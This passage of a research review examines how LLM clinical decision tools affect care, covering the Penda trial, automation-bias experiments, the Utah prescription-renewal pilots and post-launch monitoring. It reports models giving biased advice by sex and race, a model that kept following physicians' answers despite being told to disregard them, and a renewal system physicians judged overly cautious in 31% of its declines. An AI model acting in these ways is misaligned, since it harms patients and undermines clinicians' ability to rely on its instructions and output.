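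According to a figure caption, the panel judged "whether the clinician's decision to adhere or not adhere was clinically justified", but the caption gives no criteria. Since the panel considered most of the advice sound, the panel probably objected to clinicians who followed only part of the advice. Some of these clinicians may have had a good reason that was missing from the record, such as a drug being out of stock. The 28.4% figure therefore does not reliably measure how well clinicians tell good advice from bad.

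### Which patients the trial compared

The trial provides little evidence about fairness. Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect differed between children and adults, day and night visits, weekday and weekend visits, or patients with and without certain conditions, such as high blood pressure and diabetes. But some of these groups were very small. Only 356 patients came at night, which would mean seven or eight failures at the trial's average rate.

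The listed subgroups do not include sex, language, income, insurance or ethnicity. One analysis adjusted for sex, but adjustment does not show whether the tool helped women as much as men. If AI Consult flagged possible heart problems less often in women, as two models in the triage study described earlier might, a larger benefit for men could leave the trial's average unchanged.

### Why better decisions may not improve short-term outcomes

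The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but results from the 2025 rollout suggest that a drop this large was too much to expect. The tool reduced treatment errors by 13% in that rollout. Even if errors caused every treatment failure and were all equally dangerous, 13% fewer errors would reduce the failure rate only to about 1.75%.

The usual formula shows how many patients a trial would need to detect such a change. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference,

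patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial's planners multiplied their sample size by 1.5. With that adjustment, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 7,000 patients in total, before allowing for dropouts. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.75% would take about 139,000. That happens to match the number of people that Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told Michigan Public would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

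Many errors in primary care also have no visible effect within two weeks. A child with a cold will usually recover even if the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later. If the boy with the heart defect had been in the trial and Njeri had missed it, the researchers would have counted a treatment failure only if the defect had come to light within 14 days.

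Some outcome measures can make worse care look better. In the 2025 rollout, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they want. A patient who is rightly refused an antibiotic may therefore leave dissatisfied and go to another clinic.

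Researchers have to choose between measures that respond quickly to a tool and those that matter more to patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that changes in mortality are clinically meaningful but hard to attribute to an LLM because so much else affects them. One solution is to study a more dangerous illness. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a US study of 6,848 pneumonia patients in which decision support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. That tool was not an LLM, but the result suggests that advice to clinicians can affect survival when many patients are at risk and the software is part of the normal workflow.

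### Did the care improve, or only the notes?

A less favorable explanation for the Penda results is that clinicians' notes improved more than their care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study that could distinguish better notes from better care. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients in 2025. They wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then independently examined and treated the same patient, so the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. A software error initially presented the plans in a fixed order, so the ratings cover only about 450 patients.

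The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of cases said that the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in less than one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medication fell by 2.5 percentage points, while tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

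The effects on laboratory testing were also mixed. The LLM's feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anemia. It did not help them detect more cases of any of the three conditions.

Academic physicians who read the records of 59 of these patients, but did not examine them, judged that the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients judged the reduction to be about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

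Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The academic physicians may have better understood the long-term risks, in which case the benefit was real. Or the physicians at the clinic may have known, from talking to the patients, that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work.

Both Penda studies also relied on physicians reading records to judge the quality of care, so the improvements they reported may be overstated in the same way. But the Nigerian result may not apply fully to Penda, because its clinical officers may be better able to use an LLM's advice. The Nigerian health workers train mainly for prevention and basic care, and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician.

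### Other tests in live care

Other recent studies have tested whether an LLM can fit into patient care, not whether it improves health. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental system that interviewed patients by text before urgent-care appointments while a physician supervised. Evaluators rated its communication highly, and 98% of patients went on to their appointment. AMIE ran in a separate web application, not in the clinic's EHR.

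A hospital in Haifa, Israel, uses a system called SHAKED to suggest diagnoses and treatments in its emergency departments. Its developers say in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) that it has cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes, though neither figure measures patients' health.

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED in an emergency department. According to *Nature Medicine*'s summary, the hospital integrated it safely, but clinicians used it less as the pilot went on. At Penda, clinicians began resolving more of the red alerts only after managers improved the software and started coaching them. A hospital that installs a similar tool without such coaching and improvements may see results closer to Penda's first month.

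## Does a clinician in the loop catch the model's errors?

Clinicians catch some of a model's errors, but in most experiments wrong advice made their decisions worse, even when they were trained to use the model. They are less likely to catch bias, because advice that is unfair to a group can look reasonable for each patient in it.

### What the principle assumes

US medical organizations agree that AI should support clinical judgment without replacing it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes the American College of Physicians as saying that AI tools "should complement and not supplant the logic and decision making of physicians". The American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" to make the same point.

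A clinician can catch the model's errors only if he has time to check the advice, can tell that it is wrong and is willing to overrule it. In the hypothetical consultation, the model might suggest an antacid for the woman with an ache between her shoulder blades and not mention her heart. The clinician has perhaps ten minutes. Nothing on the screen is false, so he has to think of heart disease himself. He then has to order an electrocardiogram that the software did not suggest and explain the delay to a patient who expected to go home.

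### Trained physicians and deliberate errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of whether training protects physicians from an LLM's mistakes. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

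Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which participants had received the errors. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps.

| Measure | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
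| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw difference is the gap between the two averages. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model. Such models usually correct for chance imbalances between the groups, such as one having stronger physicians, which can matter when each group has only 22 people.

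Both averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the raw loss on the flawed cases was twice the six-case average, or about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the top diagnosis. The physicians would then have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may have avoided the errors by never reading them.

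The trial had no group that worked without the model, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In the flawed group, the advice was deliberately wrong on half of the cases. A tool that is wrong less often would mislead physicians on fewer cases, but they might trust it more in each of those cases.

An experiment with mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

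*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease, cites an older study from clinical practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases and rejected it in the rest. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

One trial in live care found no sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the assessments had little visible influence of any kind, so the trial provides little evidence about tools that do change decisions.

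### Why bias is harder to see than a mistake

A clinician can often check a factual mistake against the chart. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that stated a patient had a fever. A physician noticed that the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold for fever, and the model withdrew the statement.

Biased output seldom contains a false statement that a clinician could catch. In the 2024 *Lancet Digital Health* study mentioned earlier, GPT-4 ranked anxiety as a more likely diagnosis for women than for men in a case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Anxiety can cause breathlessness, so a physician who reads the woman's list sees nothing odd about it. To notice the difference, she would need the list for an otherwise identical man, which she doesn't have. Emily Alsentzer, an author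 of the study, told Brigham and Women's Hospital that clinicians who look at one case at a time will find systemic bias very hard to spot.

A clinician could in principle notice the pattern over many patients. Suppose a model recommends a heart test for 50% of men and 46% of women with similar symptoms. She would need about 2,400 patients of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, by the formula used earlier for the Penda trial. If she saw ten such patients a week, half of them women, she would have to keep careful records for more than nine years. Even a gap of 80% against 60% would take nearly four months to detect, and real patients also differ in many ways besides sex, which makes the pattern harder to see.

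*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* treats systematic errors as a greater concern than occasional ones because a biased model repeatedly disadvantages the same patients, while random mistakes are spread across all patients.

### Does biased advice change what clinicians do?

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians in the US and Canada. Each clinician read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or White and whether the summary described him as Muslim.

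Some clinicians received no advice. Others received advice from a version of GPT-2, an early LLM, that the researchers had trained either to treat the groups equally or to suggest calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call for police help or a flag that only marked the call as having a risk of violence.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. In the second and third columns, a figure above 1 means clinicians were more likely to call the police for that group. The last column shows how strongly they followed the model when it recommended calling the police or raised a flag.

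| What clinicians saw | Black men compared with White men | Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | Influence of the model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Without advice, the clinicians showed no sign of bias. When they received biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were about 50% higher for Black men and for Muslim men. With biased flags, neither difference was statistically significant. Clinical training gave little protection, since biased recommendations had a similar effect on 103 people without medical expertise.

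The advantage of flags is clearest in the last column, where the gap between 2.82 and 0.87 is too large to be chance. The advantage is less certain for race, because the margins of error are wide enough that 1.54 and 1.12 could reflect the same effect. But clinicians followed the unbiased model less closely when it used flags, so a hospital that adopts flags may lose some of the benefit of good advice.

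The experiment has other limits. The summaries stated race outright, which may have made clinicians more careful and hidden a bias they would show in practice. The choice between calling an ambulance and calling the police is also not strictly medical, although hospital staff make similar choices about restraints and security guards.

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians spot a bad model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations do help by asking 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to decide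 whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

The researchers built some models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia.

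| Help from the model | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmap recovered about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. These models were not LLMs, and a clinician may find a written reason easier to judge than a heatmap on an X-ray.

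Physicians did better in a later study that tested written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarizes the study, by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. When the tool was wrong, an LLM's fluent explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%. Primary care physicians stayed about as accurate as before, while medical students were more likely than experienced physicians to defer. The results may differ from Jabbour's because a physician can compare an explanation of a skin condition with what she sees, which is harder to do with a judgment that combines an X-ray, blood tests and a history.

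Good advice could also widen a gap if clinicians applied it more readily to some patients than to others. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) examined this with 50 US physicians in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. Each physician watched a video of an actor describing tiredness and shortness of breath after a walk. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians answered four questions, consulted GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

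At first, only 12% of the physicians chose the correct response, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, and 26% would have waited a week to see the patient again. After GPT-4's help, the average score rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, a gain of about 18 percentage points for each. The physicians had scored higher for the Black woman from the start, the reverse of what an earlier study with the same videos had found, and the gap stayed about the same after GPT-4's help.

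This is mildly reassuring about one possible source of unfairness, that physicians might use good advice less well for some patients than for others. Physicians used GPT-4's advice about equally well for the two patients, though with 25 physicians in each group the trial could have missed a moderate difference. The trial did not test whether physicians would resist biased advice, because GPT-4's prepared answers to the first two questions were the same for both patients, and its suggestions did not change when the researchers repeated their questions with different identities.

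### When clinicians reject good advice

A clinician can also fail by overruling a model that is right. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested software that detects a dangerously narrowed heart valve from ultrasound measurements. The software identified every severe case in the study, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of them. Seeing the software's advice changed the cardiologists' diagnoses little, and the most experienced changed theirs least. The advice did make their reports faster and more consistent with one another.

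Psychologists call this tendency algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Clinicians at Penda may have rejected some red alerts for this reason.

Hospitals therefore can't solve the problem by telling clinicians to be more skeptical, because general skepticism would reduce automation bias but also lead them to reject more good advice. Clinicians need to trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong, which requires some information about whether a given piece of advice is right.

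### Could the model do better alone?

The argument for removing the clinician began with a trial in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with an LLM and 74% for those with only conventional resources, such as reference works. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, yet physicians gained little from having access to it.

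Everett and colleagues tried to fix this by changing how the physicians and the model worked together. They gave the same cases to 70 physicians and instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the model's opinion and 82% after. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's final score.

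Most of the gap had disappeared, and the authors credit the new design, since the model's own score had barely changed. The physicians were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Among physicians who answered before getting the model's help, that help raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered them in 8%.

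In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, reported by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once a model is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who check its work will tend to make the results worse. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, in which combining people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

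The argument depends on how selective the clinician is. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The clinician corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but also replaces a share *w* of its right answers with wrong ones. The share of wrong decisions after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*. The table shows what happens when a clinician corrects half of the wrong answers and changes 5% of the right ones to wrong ones.

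| Model's error rate alone | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 7.3% |

The same clinician, equally careful each time, improves the weaker models' answers but makes the best model's answers worse. A better model leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake, so she has to overrule it more selectively to help.

This calculation counts all errors equally, though some matter much more to patients. If the clinician catches the errors that could kill someone and introduces only trivial ones, her review is worth having even in the last row. The calculation also needs real values for *e*, *c* and *w*, and most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge. They also note that a few recent studies still found physicians equal to or better than AI, including in cases with unusual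 features. One of these authors runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI.

For bias, *c* may be close to zero, because the clinician can't see what needs correcting. Removing the clinician could still increase bias. In the hotline experiment, clinicians followed the biased model only some of the time, so they probably passed on less bias than the model would have if it had acted alone.

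### Utah's pilots

Utah is the first US state to test AI that renews prescriptions. Under an agreement with the company Doctronic, an AI system asks patients about their health and can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug or renew a controlled one. Existing laws don't allow AI to renew prescriptions, but state officials waived the laws' requirements and the FDA signaled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

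In the pilot's first phase, which covers 250 patients, a physician has to authorize every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so Fortune's (2026) report in January that the system was prescribing with "no doctor required" was premature. Accounts of the second phase differ. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes a later review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

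Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

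These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each case from information the system had gathered. If reviewers tend to accept a machine's advice, they would often agree with it whether or not it was good. In an independent check, physicians would decide some cases without seeing the system's recommendation.

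The pilot has so far produced no published comparison between patient groups. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update written about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents and describes plans to measure effects on specific populations later. In April the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, but the program has grown instead. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the program had four pilots and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined.

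### Accountability, context and consent

Some arguments for leaving the final decision to a human don't depend on whether the clinician or the model scores higher. Defenders argue that someone has to answer for a bad decision, which a model cannot do, and that recommending a treatment involves a judgment about values, such as how much pain is worth how much risk. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, considers how people can keep such judgments as their own and suggests software that supplies evidence without recommending an action. The question of accountability has arisen in Utah, where the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

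A clinician's signature does not guarantee accountability. Mingels (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians reported little legal or organizational help with errors or uncertainty when they use decision support. If a clinician has a few minutes to review advice and cannot see the bias in it, making her responsible gives an injured patient someone to blame but doesn't make the advice safer.

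The reply about context is stronger. Written cases contain facts that someone has already collected, and Everett and colleagues point out that collecting them is a core part of diagnosis. A model that outscores physicians on such cases might still miss a patient's blue lips or her fear of answering with her husband in the room. In the Nigerian study described earlier, physicians who had examined the patients saw much less benefit in an LLM's advice than physicians who had only read the records. The advantage of being with the patient may shrink as models gain access to audio and video.

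It also assumes that the alternative is a physician with time to look. Utah officials defend the prescription pilot partly as a way to prevent gaps in medication, especially in rural areas with few doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce makes a similar case for a second pilot, noting that most of the state's counties have a designated shortage of mental-health providers. An imperfect renewal may be better than none for a patient who would otherwise run out of a blood pressure drug.

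Patients may also want a person to decide, and their consent matters even if the model is more accurate. The evidence on their wishes is limited. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* found that US respondents favored human-centered care, but it used an online convenience sample that was 65% male and included few young adults. The present arrangement also raises a consent problem, because a patient who hears that "a doctor makes the final decision" may reasonably expect the doctor to do more than look quickly at a finished plan.

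### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on a model for years may become worse at checking it, which would lower *c* in the formula above. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which endoscopists' unassisted performance declined after they had worked with AI.

The endoscopy evidence is only indirect evidence about LLMs. An endoscopist looks for growths on a moving image, and the software marks them as they appear. Diagnosis from a history is slower and involves more parts. An LLM's written explanation could teach a clinician something that a box on a screen can't, but it could also spare her the reasoning, and she might then lose the skill faster. No long-term study seems to have measured clinicians' unaided diagnosis before and after years of LLM use.

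The risk may be greatest for trainees. Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong ratings most often in the mammogram experiment, and medical students deferred more than experienced physicians in Xu's study. If experience protects clinicians, trainees who consult a model on every case may never develop that protection. A teaching hospital could easily test for this by having residents diagnose some cases without the model each year.

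### Designs that help

Software can describe a finding and leave the action to the clinician, as the flags did in the hotline experiment. For the woman with the aching back, it might display "possible cardiac symptoms, no electrocardiogram on record". But a flag is not neutral, because somebody chose what it marks. *Owning Decisions* makes this point about descriptive systems generally. A model that fails to connect a woman's symptoms with her heart would not raise this flag.

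Clinicians can also benefit from cues about how reliable each recommendation is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic-light color for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

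This is the most direct evidence that a design can reduce automation bias with a recent LLM, but it may not extend to bias against patients. The other models had to spot errors that researchers had planted, and they would be less likely to spot errors they make themselves. All nine models in the *Nature Medicine* study recommended too many mental-health assessments for some groups, so a panel of similar models might approve such a recommendation.

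Another option is to use the model as a second reader, which comments only after the clinician has reached a conclusion. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians read chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and then saw an AI alert. In about two thirds of the subtle cases they had missed, the alert led them to order a CT scan. The AI was correct on every image, so the study didn't test how physicians respond to false alarms.

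In Xu's study, even physicians deferred more to the AI when its recommendation came first, which supports having clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the advice. But in Everett's trial, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. The model was usually right in those cases, so deferring to it helped. Asking for the clinician's judgment first is therefore most useful where the model is often wrong or its mistakes are dangerous.

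The software should also withhold the clinician's judgment from the model until the model has answered. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the model's list included all three of the physicians' diagnoses 48% of the time when physicians entered their answers along with the case, but only 3% of the time when the model answered first. The model was instructed to disregard the physicians' answers but seems to have followed them anyway. Such a second opinion can repeat the clinician's mistake and make her more confident in it.

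Recording a plan before seeing the model's advice takes time, perhaps too much to do for every patient in a ten-minute visit. A hospital could require it only for high-risk decisions, such as sending home someone with chest pain, or for a random sample of visits. The hospital would then know what clinicians planned before the advice and what they did after it. By comparing how those decisions changed for women and men over thousands of visits, it could find a bias that no single clinician would notice.

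## What should be monitored after launch, and can it reveal unfairness?

Monitoring can reveal unfair advice, but only if a hospital compares groups of patients and reviews enough cases from the smaller ones. Suppose a tool gives unsafe advice to 4% of patients, and an update doubles that rate for a group that makes up one patient in 20. The overall rate rises to just 4.2%, and a hospital that tracks only the overall rate will probably attribute the increase to chance.

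### The Epic sepsis model

People usually argue for local validation by pointing to software that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Epic Systems, an EHR software company, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that a 2021 external validation found the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its positive results were correct. Its AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a patient with the disease a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Other external validations of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

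*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the poor results. For example, the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a clinician already suspected an infection. It also transferred poorly from one hospital to another.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It beat the old version at every site, but its performance still varied.

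| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flags that are right at that cutoff | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

With these cutoffs, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with false alarms.

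The figures also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis encounters in which the patient met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. Epic advises ignoring scores from that period. A hospital therefore has to count patients for whom a tool gave no usable advice as well as those for whom it gave wrong advice.

More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the critical study, so publishing a bad result does not ensure that hospitals act on it.

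### What can change under an LLM tool

An LLM tool needs the same local check, and more of its parts can change afterwards. The vendor can replace the model, which is probably why Hyperscribe's scores jumped. Someone can also edit the instructions. In Young and Matthews's triage study, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to ignore identity gave it a gender bias it had barely shown before.

A tool can also drift without anyone modifying it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in coding systems, devices and data from other software as possible causes. For instance, if a laboratory renamed its troponin test, the software that selects results for the LLM might no longer find it. A conventional risk score might fail visibly without that result, but an LLM would receive a shorter record and could write equally fluent advice.

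Patients and staff can change too. A hospital may open a clinic in a district where many people need an interpreter, or a disease may become rarer, which makes a positive result less likely to be right. Staff may start asking the tool new kinds of questions or checking its answers less. Coaching can also change how they respond to the same alerts, as it did at Penda.

A hospital can detect changes in the model or its instructions by rerunning a fixed set of test cases every month and after every update. If the set includes pairs that differ only in the patient's identity, the same run also checks for new bias. Fixed cases can't reveal changes in records, patients or staff. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) describes statistical tests that detect changes in the records by comparing incoming data with earlier data. To compare notes, software can convert each one into an embedding,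 a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These tests don't measure whether the advice has got worse, and a change confined to a small group will barely affect the overall result.

### What each layer of monitoring can catch

All the other layers depend on a log. For every use of the tool, the log should store the exact text the model received, the versions of the model and instructions, the output, what appeared on the clinician's screen and what the clinician did next. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) lists version management and the ability to trace answers to their sources among the controls that generative tools need. Without version records, a team that sees errors rise in June can't tell whether an update in May was responsible. The display record matters too, because after the infant with low oxygen died at Penda, it remained unclear whether the clinician had seen the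 model's alerts.

Technical failures, such as timeouts, empty replies and attachments that don't load, are the easiest problems to count. Hospitals should count them separately for each group of patients. If long records cause more timeouts, patients with complicated histories will go without advice more often, and a review of the advice itself would not show this.

In sampled expert review, clinicians read a random selection of outputs alongside the patients' records and judge whether the advice was safe. The selection has to be random because a review of warnings alone, like the one at Penda, can't show how often the tool missed a problem. Reviewers may share the bias they are looking for. If they too think an antacid is reasonable for a woman with an aching back, they will mark the advice as safe. A written standard, such as an electrocardiogram for anyone with specified symptoms, reduces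 this risk.

Comments from clinicians arrive quickly and are inexpensive to collect, but they cover only what clinicians notice and choose to report. The software can record each time a clinician overrides its advice, with no extra effort from the clinician, but overrides are hard to interpret. A fall in overrides could mean that the advice has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it. Equal override rates for men and women wouldn't show that the advice is fair, because clinicians rarely notice advice that is biased but plausible.

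Patient outcomes matter most, but they are slow to reveal a problem. Detecting a plausible effect of Penda's tool on treatment failures would take about 139,000 patients, and comparing that effect between groups would take more. Hospitals seldom have outcome evidence from before launch. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that only three of the AI devices authorized by the FDA had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Outcome records can also hide unfairness. A hospital learns that it missed a heart attack if the patient comes back, and people who can't afford a second visit are less likely to return.

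Incident reports can reveal rare, severe cases that a sample would miss. They depend on someone recognizing the harm and knowing how to report it, so a low count among patients who need an interpreter may only mean that the form is in English. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, proposes a framework that covers incident investigation, communication with patients, and redress. Telling patients that software was used would also help monitoring, because a patient who doesn't know that software suggested the antacid can't report it as a software error.

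Most of these layers would miss the error in the hypothetical consultation. If the model suggests an antacid for the woman and the clinician agrees, the log records a successful run with no override, and the clinician has no reason to report a problem. The hospital would find the error only through a sampled review, or if the woman later had a heart attack and somebody connected it with the visit.

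### Hyperscribe's four-part system

Shah and colleagues' April 2026 paper on Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into chart entries, is a rare published account of such a system in use. They combined four kinds of monitoring and tested each new version on the same 823 cases before release.

| Part | What the team measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric checks | Scores for seven versions, using the clinicians' scoring guides | Median rose from 84% to about 95% |
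| Live feedback | 107 comments from clinicians over three months | Error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%, and positive remarks rose from 14% to 45% |
| Technical performance | Speed and failed attempts | Median of 8.1 seconds per audio segment; 6.6% of attempts hit an error, but retries brought completion to 99.6% |
| Cost | Computing and clinicians' time | About $3,600 to test each version, plus 919 hours of clinicians' time |

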